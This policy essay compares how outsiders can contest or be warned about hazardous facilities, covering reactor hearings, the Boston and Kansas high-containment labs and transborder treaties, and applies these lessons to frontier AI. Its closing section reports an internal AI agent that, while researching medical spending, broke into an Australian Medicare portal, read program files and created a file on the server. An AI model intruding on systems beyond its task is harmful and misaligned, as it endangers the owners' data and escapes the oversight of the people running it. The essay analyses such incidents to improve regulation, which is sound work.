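American reactor hearings are getting shorter. A 2024 act of Congress and an executive order of May 2025 called for quicker licensing, and the order allows at most 18 months for a decision on a new reactor. In November 2025 the NRC (2025) rescinded some of its hearing procedures without asking for public comment, reasoning that the change did not affect outsiders' substantive rights. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), which took effect on 15 May, loosened the separate hearing that the law requires for a new reactor even when nobody objects. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that the change allows an informal meeting instead.

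National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) summarises a final rule on contested cases, which the NRC published on 3 November and which applies to cases it announces from 3 December. The rule sorts cases into three tracks by the complexity of the application. The NRC expects to finish most cases in 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. The rules on standing and the basic test for contentions are unchanged, but an outsider must now name the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether the application gets something wrong or leaves it out. The agency dropped the two proposals that would have hurt small groups most: a ban on representation by non-lawyers and a duty to argue the merits before the board had admitted a contention.

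Hearings will also start as soon as a board admits a contention, instead of waiting for the NRC's staff to finish the technical review. The agency's general counsel said the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). The NRC's chairman says the rule "preserves public participation" (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)).

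Formally, exposed people get a say before approval. But in 1982 the chief judge of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) licensing boards wanted outsiders to file later, because most disputes over their contentions arose from having to file before the staff's safety evaluation existed. An outsider whose hearing comes early may not be able to use the staff's own doubts as evidence. She can raise new information later, but after a set date she must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed record. The range of issues may also shrink. The NRC proposed in July to cut back its environmental reviews, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC to make revisions to NEPA use in recent executive order rulemaking* (2026), and the agency had warned in a March notice that such changes could affect what outsiders may litigate.

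### Standing without an address

In European law, having a say depends less on where people live. Under Seveso III, the "public concerned" can comment on new buildings near a hazardous site as well as on the site itself. The authority must take their opinions into account and publish its decision and the reasons for it.

The definition of that public follows the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that more than forty states and the European Union have joined, though not the United States. It covers people who are likely to be affected by the decision or who have an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet their country's requirements automatically count as having an interest, and they can go to court. Governments can't set those requirements too high. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Swedish rule that allowed appeals only from groups with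 at least 2,000 members, a threshold only two groups met. An authority also can't turn a group away for having its office abroad, whatever governments arrange between themselves. This matters for hazards that cross borders.

The convention gives outsiders the right to be heard but not to veto a decision. It also covers only environmental decisions, so an organisation could use it to challenge a chemical works but not the release of an AI model.

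### What people can contest about AI

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union don't require approval before a frontier model is released, so outsiders have no approval proceeding to join. China comes closer to requiring approval, since companies must register public chatbots with the regulator, but outsiders have no right to a hearing there.

Europe came closest to giving exposed people a say when the EU drafted its code of practice. The Commission invited written submissions in the summer of 2024 and received about 430. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups could then comment on successive drafts, in a process led by independent chairs. AI companies also had their own workshops with the chairs, and campaigners complained that this gave the companies more influence. The code covers every developer that signs it, so participants could argue about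 how companies should test their models but could not object to a particular model.

In October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of advanced AI. The witnesses, who came from AI companies or had recently left them, could put warnings on the public record, but the council was not deciding whether to approve a model.

Data centres do need permits, and their neighbours have used the permit process to oppose them. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents objected to its demands for water and power. The same month a judge in Virginia cancelled the rezoning for a huge complex in Prince William County because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. In Memphis, residents and the civil-rights organisation NAACP opposed the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus, but the county health department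 granted a permit for 15 of them.

A planning board can consider whether a data center will overload the grid, drain an aquifer or keep residents awake with noise, but it has no power to consider what the AI model trained there will be able to do. A resident who mainly fears an engineered virus therefore has to object on other grounds, such as noise. Blocking the data center may also change little, because the company can train the same model in another county.

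### Who would get in

Suppose a country creates an AI licensing agency, and a company applies to release a model it trained at a data centre in Ohio. The model can break into well-protected computers and give real help with a dangerous virus. Four outsiders ask to join the case, and the agency considers four ways of deciding whom to admit.

| Who asks | Lives within 50 miles of the data centre | Faces an injury of their own | Is a recognised organisation | Has a place on a panel drawn by lot from residents |
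|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who lives 20 miles from the data centre | Yes | No, as far as the model is concerned | No | Possibly |
| Volunteer in Poland whose software the model broke into during tests | No | Probably | No | No |
| Charity in Berlin that works on preventing pandemics | No | Only through a member with an injury | Yes | No |
| Shopkeeper in Jakarta | No | No | No | No |

The distance rule gives the nurse a say but not the shopkeeper, although the nurse is at no greater risk from the virus. If two million people live within 50 miles, the rule includes one in 4,000 of the eight billion people a pandemic could reach.

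The injury test may not work for global risks. According to the NRC's history, a "generalized grievance", which all citizens share about equally, gives no standing, and the risk of a worldwide pandemic looks much like one. However, the Supreme Court has accepted widely shared injuries when they were concrete, as in a 1998 case about voters whom a regulator had denied information on campaign money, so the pandemic risk might still qualify. And under the reasoning in the Calvert Cliffs case, which depended only on whom an accident would threaten, everyone on Earth would have standing. A hearing can't work with either no parties or eight billion, so an AI agency would have to choose parties on some basis other than exposure.

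### Choosing participants another way

Companies' first objection would be the delay. They now replace their leading models every few months, so even a six-month hearing could outlast the model it was about. The NRC holds shorter hearings for applications that reuse an approved design, because it has already settled the main questions. An AI agency could partly solve the problem the same way, by holding one long hearing on a company's safety framework, or on the first model with a new dangerous ability, and then a brief hearing or none for later models that stay within the same limits.

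Giving organisations standing is the easiest replacement to copy, since the Aarhus model has worked for decades. The agency would have to decide whom each organisation speaks for and keep a test for contentions, or it might face another Shearon Harris. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has funded AI safety groups and also invested in Anthropic. His funding doesn't make the groups' arguments wrong, but an agency should require them, and groups that AI companies pay, to disclose their funders. Most of the recognised organisations would probably come from rich countries, and the shopkeeper in Jakarta would depend on one of them to take up her case.

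Many American states have a funded public advocate who represents households when a utility asks to raise prices. For AI, such an office could employ engineers, read the unredacted documents and bring a few strong objections instead of hundreds of weak ones. A budget of $5 million a year, split equally among ten developers that each earn at least $500 million, would cost each no more than 0.1% of revenue. The main danger is capture, because a governor or president who wants the industry to grow can appoint a timid advocate. A fixed term and a guaranteed budget would help, and so would letting other organisations intervene separately, since they can embarrass an advocate who stays quiet. An advocate would still answer to one country's voters, and the other three people in the table live elsewhere.

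Citizens' panels deal best with the complaint that the same few activists always turn up. Ireland's panel of 99 people roughly matched its population, and its recommendations led to the 2018 referendum that legalised abortion. In 2021 organisers ran a worldwide panel on climate change, finding its 100 members by drawing places at random from a population map. A strictly proportional panel of that size would have about 18 members each from India and China and four from the United States. It would represent the people a pandemic could reach better than any hearing. But panels need months to learn a subject, and whoever picks the experts can steer them. The American government would also have little reason to follow a panel with four Americans on it. Panels are better suited to questions that allow months of study, such as how much risk a society should accept for faster medical research, than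 to decisions about releasing a single model.

Comments on audits would cost the least and would not delay the decision, because they come after it. Legislators could let anyone in the world comment on the redacted audit reports that Illinois will require, and oblige the auditor to answer the substantial points the following year. The main difficulty would be the volume of comments. When the American telecoms regulator asked for views on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Chatbots have since made fake comments easier to produce. The auditor could answer each distinct argument once, however many people make it, with a short deadline for any that identify a specific false statement. The Illinois audit duty starts in 2028, so legislators have time to add this procedure before the first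 report comes out.

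## Approving a local laboratory whose accident could spread worldwide

People who live near a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens can comment on it, sue over it and lobby the city government, much as they can with a reactor. But an escaped disease could spread worldwide, so the neighbours may be a tiny share of the people at risk. High-containment laboratories, those at biosafety level 3 or 4, are therefore the industrial sites most like frontier AI.

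A laboratory's biosafety level shows how much protection its work needs. Level 4 is for deadly diseases without a treatment, such as Ebola, whether or not they spread easily. The viruses that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic and the 2003 SARS outbreak are handled at level 3. In *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*, the federal judge Patti Saris (2013) quotes advice from the National Research Council of the US National Academies that some level 3 agents may pose more serious risks than level 4 agents.

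### Boston's fifteen-year approval

In September 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, granted Boston University's medical centre $128 million for a building with laboratories at both levels. The site was in the South End, a crowded part of the city next to Roxbury.

A state environmental review of the wider development had begun before anyone proposed the laboratory. The developer, an affiliate of the university, covered wind, shadows, traffic and solar glare in its draft report but left out the research. State officials then asked for a worst case. The developer's consultants imagined that someone dropped a container of dried anthrax, every containment system failed, and ten billion spores left through the exhaust in half an hour. They concluded that the danger to the public was negligible. Anthrax can kill people who inhale it,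 but it doesn't spread from person to person, so the harm in this worst case would have been limited to people exposed to the release, much as in a gas leak.

Residents sued, and a state judge rejected the review in the summer of 2006. Residents also distrusted the university because three of its researchers had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in an ordinary laboratory in 2004, and the public did not hear about it until January 2005.

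On appeal, the developer argued that state law covered only "likely" damage and that an escape was unlikely. The state's highest court ruled against it in December 2007, when the building was already 70% complete, according to The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007). Justice Francis Spina (2007), in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority*, reasoned that "likely" describes the damage an escape would do, even if the chance of an escape is remote. The developer should therefore have analysed the escape of a contagious disease. It had also failed to consider less crowded locations, although the state had told it to respond to a comment letter asking for this. Eliason and Richmond (2008), in *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary*, called the decision unusual because state officials normally have wide discretion in these reviews.

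Residents and an environmental group had also sued NIH in federal court. In October 2006 the judge let construction continue while NIH reassessed the risks, and refused to block research at biosafety levels 2 and 3. Boston University's *Court Ruling Says Biosafety Lab Construction May Continue* reported that the new review was expected to take four to six months. NIH finished the review in July 2012.

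In *Technical Input on the National Institutes of Health's Draft Supplementary Risk Assessments* (2007), the National Research Council called NIH's first draft "not sound and credible". NIH had worked with residents to choose the pathogens, and the council thought the resulting list missed the worst case. It wanted NIH to include diseases that spread easily and to use a model that responded properly to population density.

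NIH appointed a panel of 16 experts to advise on a new study and hired the consultancy Tetra Tech to write it. The National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2010) found the new plan suitable. Later that year the council objected that the consultants were using expert opinion in place of missing data about the pathogens, according to Boston University's *NRC Finds Flaws in Draft of NEIDL Risks*.

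The final assessment ran to 2,700 pages. It covered 13 pathogens and considered laboratory accidents, transport accidents, earthquakes and attacks. It compared Boston with a suburban site in Massachusetts and a rural one in New Hampshire. The risk was slightly higher in Boston, but the assessment called the differences "not substantial" and predicted that no infection would pass from one member of the public to another in 50 years. NIH confirmed its funding in *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013), and that September Judge Saris ruled in NIH's favour. She had to decide whether the agency had taken a "hard look" at the consequences, a lower standard than requiring it to choose the best site.

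NIH's comparison of sites came too late to matter much, because the Boston building was already finished and the two alternatives were empty plots. The Shoreham reactor was at much the same stage when the question of evacuation came up.

The city still had to approve the level 4 work. The Boston Public Health Commission required plans for isolating anyone exposed, and it and the Boston City Council had to receive at least 30 days' notice before each new level 4 project. The commission approved the work on 6 December 2017, by which time the laboratory had received more than 50 permits and approvals, according to Boston University's *Research On the World's Deadliest Microbes will soon begin at a Boston Lab*. The first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018 (When and Where in Boston, *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*). Mary Crotty of the Massachusetts Nurses Association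 told WGBH News (2018) that Roxbury's residents were taking "all of the risk and no benefit", and that the commission lacked the expertise to judge such projects.

### Seventy per cent in Kansas

The laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, worried farmers more than city residents. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely harms people, but it spreads very fast among cattle, pigs and sheep, and an outbreak can shut a country out of the meat trade. The United States has been free of the disease since 1929. Since 1937 the government had kept research on the live virus off the mainland, in recent decades at Plum Island, near Long Island. In January 2009 the Department of Homeland Security chose the campus of Kansas State University for Plum Island's replacement, the National Bio- and Agro-Defense Facility. About a tenth of the country's cattle live within 200 miles of the site.

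Congress's auditors doubted the department's analysis. Congress then froze the construction money until the department had assessed the site's risks and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

The department's first assessment described the risk as extremely low, but it did not combine its estimates for each kind of escape. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) combined them over the building's 50-year life and found a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth would escape and infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The council thought the true figures could be significantly higher. The department had left out the daily cleaning of the large-animal rooms, which throws virus into the air, and had not allowed for the veterinary college next door. To save money, its design also omitted the backup air filters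 that federal guidelines strongly recommend.

Congress asked for a second assessment, which in February 2012 put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 a year. The earlier estimate of 70% over 50 years works out at about 1 in 42 a year. In less than two years, the estimated yearly risk at the same site had fallen by a factor of about 1,100.

### How the estimate works, and why the answers differ

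The second assessment used event trees, which nuclear engineers also use. The method has five steps:

1. List the events that could let the virus out. The Kansas list had 142, in which virus left through the air, in liquid or solid waste, or on a person or object.
2. Estimate how often each opportunity arises and how much virus is present.
3. Follow the virus through each safeguard, such as a filter or a shower, and estimate how often the safeguard fails and how much virus gets through.
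4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, including the chance that the escaped virus infects an animal.
5. Add up the paths, then work out the total for 50 years.

As an invented example, suppose workers leave rooms with infected animals 2,000 times a year. One time in 10, the worker carries virus out. One shower in 100 fails to remove it, one worker in 100 goes near cattle too soon afterwards, and one such contact in 10 infects a cow. The chance of infecting a cow is then one in a million per exit, so the yearly risk is about 1 in 500, or roughly 10% over 50 years. An analyst who makes any three of those four estimates ten times smaller lowers the yearly risk a thousandfold, to 1 in 500,000, without telling a large lie about any one of them.

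The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found errors of this kind. For routine procedures, the risk assessment assumed a virus concentration at least 100 times too low. Its human error rates seemed to be based on neither published research nor experience, and in at least one case it assumed that workers in Kansas would make several times fewer mistakes than similar workers elsewhere.

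It also treated every failure as independent of the others. In the invented example, a worker might rush his shower because he has cows to milk at home. If one in five badly washed workers goes near cattle, instead of one in 100, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 25.

Respirators account for some of the gap between the two Kansas figures. About half of the 70% had come from workers without respirators who breathed in virus and carried it outside, so the second assessment assumed that workers would always wear respirators. Even if this halved the yearly risk, the 70% would only fall to about 45%. The assessment also expected respirators to fail 2.5% of the time, but the National Research Council pointed out that the failure rate was around 75% in a study the assessment cited, of workers after Hurricane Katrina.

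However, the council noted that foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere don't use respirators for this work, because experiments with a few strains had found that showering and changing clothes were enough. The 70% figure may therefore have been too high on this point, although the council believed the first assessment had underestimated the risk overall.

The second assessment estimated that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times as likely as ordinary work to cause a release, which implies that all ordinary work combined would cause one roughly once in a million years. The council thought estimates this small were out of line with experience of complex industrial systems. It thought the tornado and earthquake figures were too high, partly because the assessment assumed that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available virus, however strong the building.

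The council called the second assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects". Congress had not asked the council for its own estimate, and it did not produce one. A past escape allows a crude check of the revised Kansas estimate. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England, probably through leaking drains, and infected eight farms. Even if a hundred similar laboratories had each worked for 50 years without any other escape, the rate would be one escape in 5,000 laboratory-years, about nine times the revised Kansas estimate. A single event is weak evidence, but it supports the council's suspicion that the revised estimate was too low.

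Analysts can at least show how unsure they are. *Event Tree Details and Probabilities* (2024), part of a later model of laboratory accidents, gives each failure a range from the lowest to the highest plausible rate, with a peak at the typical rate if known. The result is a spread of estimates rather than one falsely precise figure.

Congress had made the construction money conditional on a review, but the review did not have to be favourable. The department went ahead and opened the building in 2023. The reviews probably improved the building, since by 2012 the council found the plans sound and in line with international standards.

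### What the reviews could and could not weigh

Outsiders found most of the serious faults at both sites. Boston's residents noticed that anthrax isn't contagious. In Kansas, the council pointed to the nearby cattle sales, where infected animals could mix with others and then travel across the country. It also pointed to the lack of isolation wards and experienced doctors for workers exposed to level 4 diseases. People who know a place are good at raising questions like these about it. The Kansas assessment was apparently written without consulting the county's own study of local hazards.

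The same focus on place also limited what reviewers considered. One question guiding the final Boston assessment was how an escape could cause disease "in the surrounding community". The second Kansas assessment modelled an outbreak in seven states. A family in Peru would have had no way to get its risk included in either assessment.

The choice of site matters less for a contagious disease than for a toxic gas. Suppose each infected person infects two others five days later. An escape that infects one person at a rural site leads to eight new cases on day 15. If an escape in a city infects eight people at once, the city outbreak is only 15 days ahead, and both then grow at the same speed. The rural site does have an advantage, because a chain that starts with one person may die out by chance, while eight chains rarely all do. But if the disease takes hold, the rural site delays its spread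 to other continents by only about two weeks.

No review had to decide whether the research was worth its risks. In Massachusetts, the state certificate confirms only that the developer has supplied the required information. In Kansas, the council's committee endorsed the need for this kind of research but said that judging the choice of site was beyond its remit. Ronald Atlas, who worked on the 2010 review, told the Lawrence Journal-World (2010) that policy makers had to decide whether the risks were acceptable. The policy makers were largely the people who wanted the laboratories. NIH paid for the Boston building and supervised its risk assessment, and the Department of Homeland Security did both in Kansas.

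Boston's city government had more say over the science than most. Its rules prohibit some research with high-risk agents altogether, whoever pays for it.

### The influenza of 1977

The 1977 H1N1 influenza is the best-known evidence that a virus escaping human custody can spread worldwide, but that evidence is disputed. The virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world within about a year. H1N1 had disappeared from people 20 years earlier, and the new virus was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, although influenza changes constantly as it passes between people. The most likely explanation is that it had been stored in a freezer. Most of those who fell ill were under about 26, because older people had been exposed to the virus before. A common estimate is 700,000 deaths, though nobody counted carefully.

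Scientists disagree about how the virus got out. A 1978 World Health Organization report dismissed the possibility of a laboratory accident because the laboratories said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. In 2004 the American virologist Peter Palese wrote that a leading Chinese colleague had blamed vaccine trials that exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015 and also found a vaccine trial more plausible than a laboratory accident. Gronvall had sat on the council's committee for the Boston assessment.

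If the trial explanation is right, better walls and filters would have made no difference, because researchers took the virus out on purpose. A hearing about where to build a laboratory would not have covered the trial either.

### Controls on the research itself

Funding rules apply to experiments wherever they take place. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In 2017 it replaced the pause with a special review of proposed experiments that could create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Only a handful of projects went through that review. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

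The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. It also paused such work in the United States until the White House issued a new policy, due within 120 days. NIH asked researchers to identify their own risky projects and suspended dozens of them. The deadline passed in September 2025 without the new policy, so laboratories had to guess which research it would restrict.

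Unlike a city council's rules, these can apply to a laboratory in another country, but only if it takes the money. In 2022 researchers at the Boston University laboratory combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the original Covid virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice they infected, compared with 100% for the original. The city's health commission had approved the work. NIH officials asked why nobody had consulted them, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself.

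American law requires anyone who holds the most dangerous pathogens, whatever their source of funding, to register and have their staff checked. Regulators can enforce this only if they know the laboratory exists. In December 2022 a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse. The warehouse contained an unlicensed private laboratory with hundreds of mice and containers labelled as holding dangerous pathogens.

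Residents of Fort Collins, Colorado, have campaigned against Colorado State University's plan to use federal money to construct a building for a colony of research bats. The university already studied bat viruses nearby, so blocking the building alone would not have ended the research that worried residents.

### What carries over to AI

The Massachusetts court's reading of "likely" would apply easily to AI. A regulator could require each developer to assume that its safeguards had failed, with the model's weights stolen or its agents loose on the internet, and then describe the damage. At least one scenario should involve a harm that spreads by itself, or a developer might choose the equivalent of anthrax, which rarely spreads between people. The Department of Homeland Security's 2008 draft study similarly began by assuming that a release had occurred.

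This approach doesn't require a reliable probability, which AI developers are even less able to provide than the Kansas analysts were. If a law allowed any laboratory with a yearly risk below 1 in 10,000, the Kansas laboratory would pass easily under the second estimate but exceed the limit by a factor of more than 200 under the first. A similar limit for AI models would give companies a strong reason to adjust their assumptions until their models passed.

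The Kansas case is also a reason to give independent reviewers more power than Congress gave them. A legislature could forbid the release of a model until reviewers with full access had accepted the company's analysis, not just commented on it. Illinois's audits will fall well short of that requirement.

Boston's rule requiring notice before each new project would suit AI companies too, because some of the danger arises during testing, as it did with the Hugging Face intrusion. If an agency received 30 days' notice of every test of dangerous hacking abilities, it could ask how the company had isolated the computers, without holding a hearing on each test.

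Regulating the building would work less well for AI than for a laboratory. The level 4 laboratory in Boston, one of only 11 in the country, has airlocks, double air filters and a rule that two researchers must be present. Closing it would stop much of its work until somebody found space in another. Training a frontier model also takes an enormous building, but using the finished model doesn't. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up two terabytes. It would fit on a single drive and take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. A thief would need powerful computers to run it, but could rent them in many countries.

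Site controls are therefore most useful while the only copies of the weights are on the site. They could cover who may handle the weights, how the company encrypts them and what an alarm does when someone moves them. If the company publishes the weights or a thief copies them, the site permit can no longer contain the risk.

Pathogens are moving partly in the same direction. In 2005 scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, using gene sequences from the preserved tissue of people it had killed. Those sequences are public, so locking up the remaining samples can't permanently prevent others from obtaining the virus. Rebuilding it still takes a laboratory and people with rare skills, which offers some protection. An AI model that could guide a beginner through the work would weaken that protection too.

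Governments have little influence over frontier developers through research funding, because these companies raise most of their money from investors and customers. A government could put safety conditions in its own contracts, which would apply to a company's work in every country. A company that disliked the conditions could pay for the work itself, as Boston University did.

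## Notifying and consulting other countries

No foreign government had a formal part in approving the laboratories in Boston and Kansas, although a disease that escaped from either could have crossed a border. Treaties on reactors, chemical works and some other hazards give foreign governments a chance to comment beforehand and a right to a warning when something goes wrong. Lawyers call the country where the hazard is located the "state of origin" and a country it could harm an "affected state". The industrial treaties identify affected states mainly by distance and by where wind and water could carry the harm.

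### Before a government approves a hazard

The Espoo Convention of 1991, which binds most European countries, Canada and the European Union, has the most detailed procedure. A government that is considering a new reactor near its border has to take these steps:

1. Screening: check whether the project is on the convention's list, which includes reactors, oil refineries and large dams, and whether it is likely to do significant harm across a border.
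2. Notice: tell every country that it thinks may be affected, no later than it tells its own public.
3. Assessment: make sure that somebody studies the effects, including those abroad, and send the study to the countries that want to take part.
4. Consultation: discuss alternatives and safeguards with those countries, and let their residents comment on the same terms as its own.
5. Decision: take the replies into account, and send the other countries the decision with its reasons.

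The other countries have no veto, and they depend on the state of origin to notify them. In 2004 Ukraine opened the first part of a shipping canal through the Danube delta without notifying Romania. Romania used its right under the convention to ask for an inquiry, and in 2006, almost two years after the opening, three experts concluded that significant harm across the border was likely.

Britain did not formally notify its neighbours about the Hinkley Point C reactors, because it considered serious harm abroad unlikely. In 2016 the Espoo Convention's compliance committee found that Britain should have done so, since nobody could rule out a severe accident.

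Countries outside the convention still have some duties, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has set out case by case. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two pulp mills on their shared river without first informing a joint river commission, as a 1975 treaty required. The companies had given the commission some information, but the Court held that this did not replace notice from the government. It also held that general international law requires an environmental assessment, even without a treaty, when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. But the Court found no proof of unlawful pollution, and the one mill that had opened kept running.

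The Court settled the order of the steps in 2015, when it ruled on two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. A government must first check for a risk of significant harm abroad. If it finds one, it must carry out an assessment, and if the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other country. Nicaragua's plan to dredge a border river posed no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to assess the plan or notify Costa Rica. Costa Rica had built a road along the same river for more than 100 kilometres without first assessing it. The Court ruled that this was unlawful, although Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm.

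The Court's sequence protects the affected state less than Espoo's, under which the other country learns of the project early enough to correct the study. Under the Court's sequence, a government that believes a developer's low estimate of the risk never has to notify the other country, and the Kansas estimates show how much such an estimate can change.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to write down the general rules in its 2001 articles on prevention. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but lawyers often cite them. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, and they apply whether or not the countries share a border. Under the articles, a government that has notified other countries of a project must wait up to six months for their reply before authorising it.

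### After an accident has started

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, detected radioactivity on a worker's shoes, and Swedish officials began questioning Moscow. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

By September governments had agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when a radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The state of origin must "forthwith" notify the countries that are or may be physically affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which passes the warning on. The state must then send the facts others need to forecast the cloud's movement, such as the time, the place, the weather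 and the amount released. Every party keeps a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

A chemical fire in the same year led to a similar treaty. In November 1986, water used to fight the fire washed pesticides from a Sandoz warehouse near Basel into the Rhine. The chemicals killed fish for hundreds of kilometres, and countries downstream complained that the warning came late. Under the UN's Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents (1992), governments must tell neighbours about dangerous sites in advance and warn them without delay after an accident.

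Guidelines to the 1992 convention help governments decide which sites it covers. For fires, explosions and toxic gas, the site has to be within 15 kilometres of the border. For chemicals that could poison a river, one test is whether the site is within about two days' flow upstream of the border. For a river that moves at one metre per second, that is about 173 kilometres.

### Whether due diligence covers AI

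None of these treaties covers AI models. A data centre near a border could fall under the Espoo Convention if its power station had a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, but the governments would then discuss the station's air pollution rather than what the AI model could do.

Any existing duty to warn other countries about an AI model would have to come from due diligence, a state's general duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have notified shipping in general and warned the approaching ships.

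Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies to hacking, the closest precedent for a runaway AI agent. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argued in 2021 that several existing duties of care already apply online, because international law covers new technology without governments having to agree on a special rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, concludes that a state that knows of a serious cyber operation from its territory must take feasible steps to stop it. Most of the experts, however, rejected a duty to prevent such operations in advance.

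In 2021 the British government took the view that states had not yet done enough in practice to establish a binding rule of this kind. Eric Jensen and Sean Watts, two American lawyers, worried in 2017 that holding a state responsible for failing to stop a private hacker would also give the victim a legal excuse to retaliate against that state.

The argument is harder to make when an AI agent breaks in without instructions, because a government can hardly warn anyone about an intrusion that the developer has not noticed. The Commission's 2001 articles also cover only "physical consequences", which would include an engineered virus or a hospital without power but probably not a few stolen files. The general duty therefore probably covers the worst AI harms but not most of the incidents that have happened.

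The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change made it easier to argue that the duty extends to worldwide harm. It applied the duty of prevention to the whole climate system, where harm does not pass from one country to its neighbour. However, the opinion concerned the environment, as a government with large AI companies to defend would point out.

Reporting laws could strengthen the duty to notify other countries, though their drafters may not have intended this. International law treats a California agency as part of the United States. If a company told the state's Office of Emergency Services about a runaway AI agent, the United States would arguably know about it, much as Albania knew about the mines in its waters.

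### Eighty-three days

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Dates are in Australian time.

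| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
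| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government has made the breach public | 97 |

The figure of 84 days between the breach and the notice, given in some accounts, mixes the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email.

The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes The Guardian. But he was angry about the delay, telling reporters, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI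 agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

For the first 54 of the 92 days before the Australian prime minister's office knew of the breach, OpenAI had no record of it. The company found the breach only by reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then had a record for 29 days without telling Australia. The delay over the last nine days was Australia's. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day.

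Sweden detected Chernobyl with its own instruments, but Australian government systems missed the intrusion, and Albanese asked investigators to find out why. The first notice came from a company rather than the US government, so under the reasoning in *Pulp Mills* it would not count as notice from the state of origin. But the company's email was more useful to the agency's technicians than a diplomatic note would have been, because it described the flaw and offered a briefing.

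### Reporting deadlines and who receives the reports

The deadlines in the AI laws all run from when the company learns of the incident. The table applies each law to the Medicare breach as if it had been in force and had covered the incident, counting from 12 August.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Latest date for Medicare | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 27 August | 69 |
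| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 17 August | 59 |

Even under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would have come 57 days after the breach. Cutting the deadline to one hour would have shortened the delay by less than three days, while a company that checked its agents' logs every week could have reported the breach more than a month sooner.

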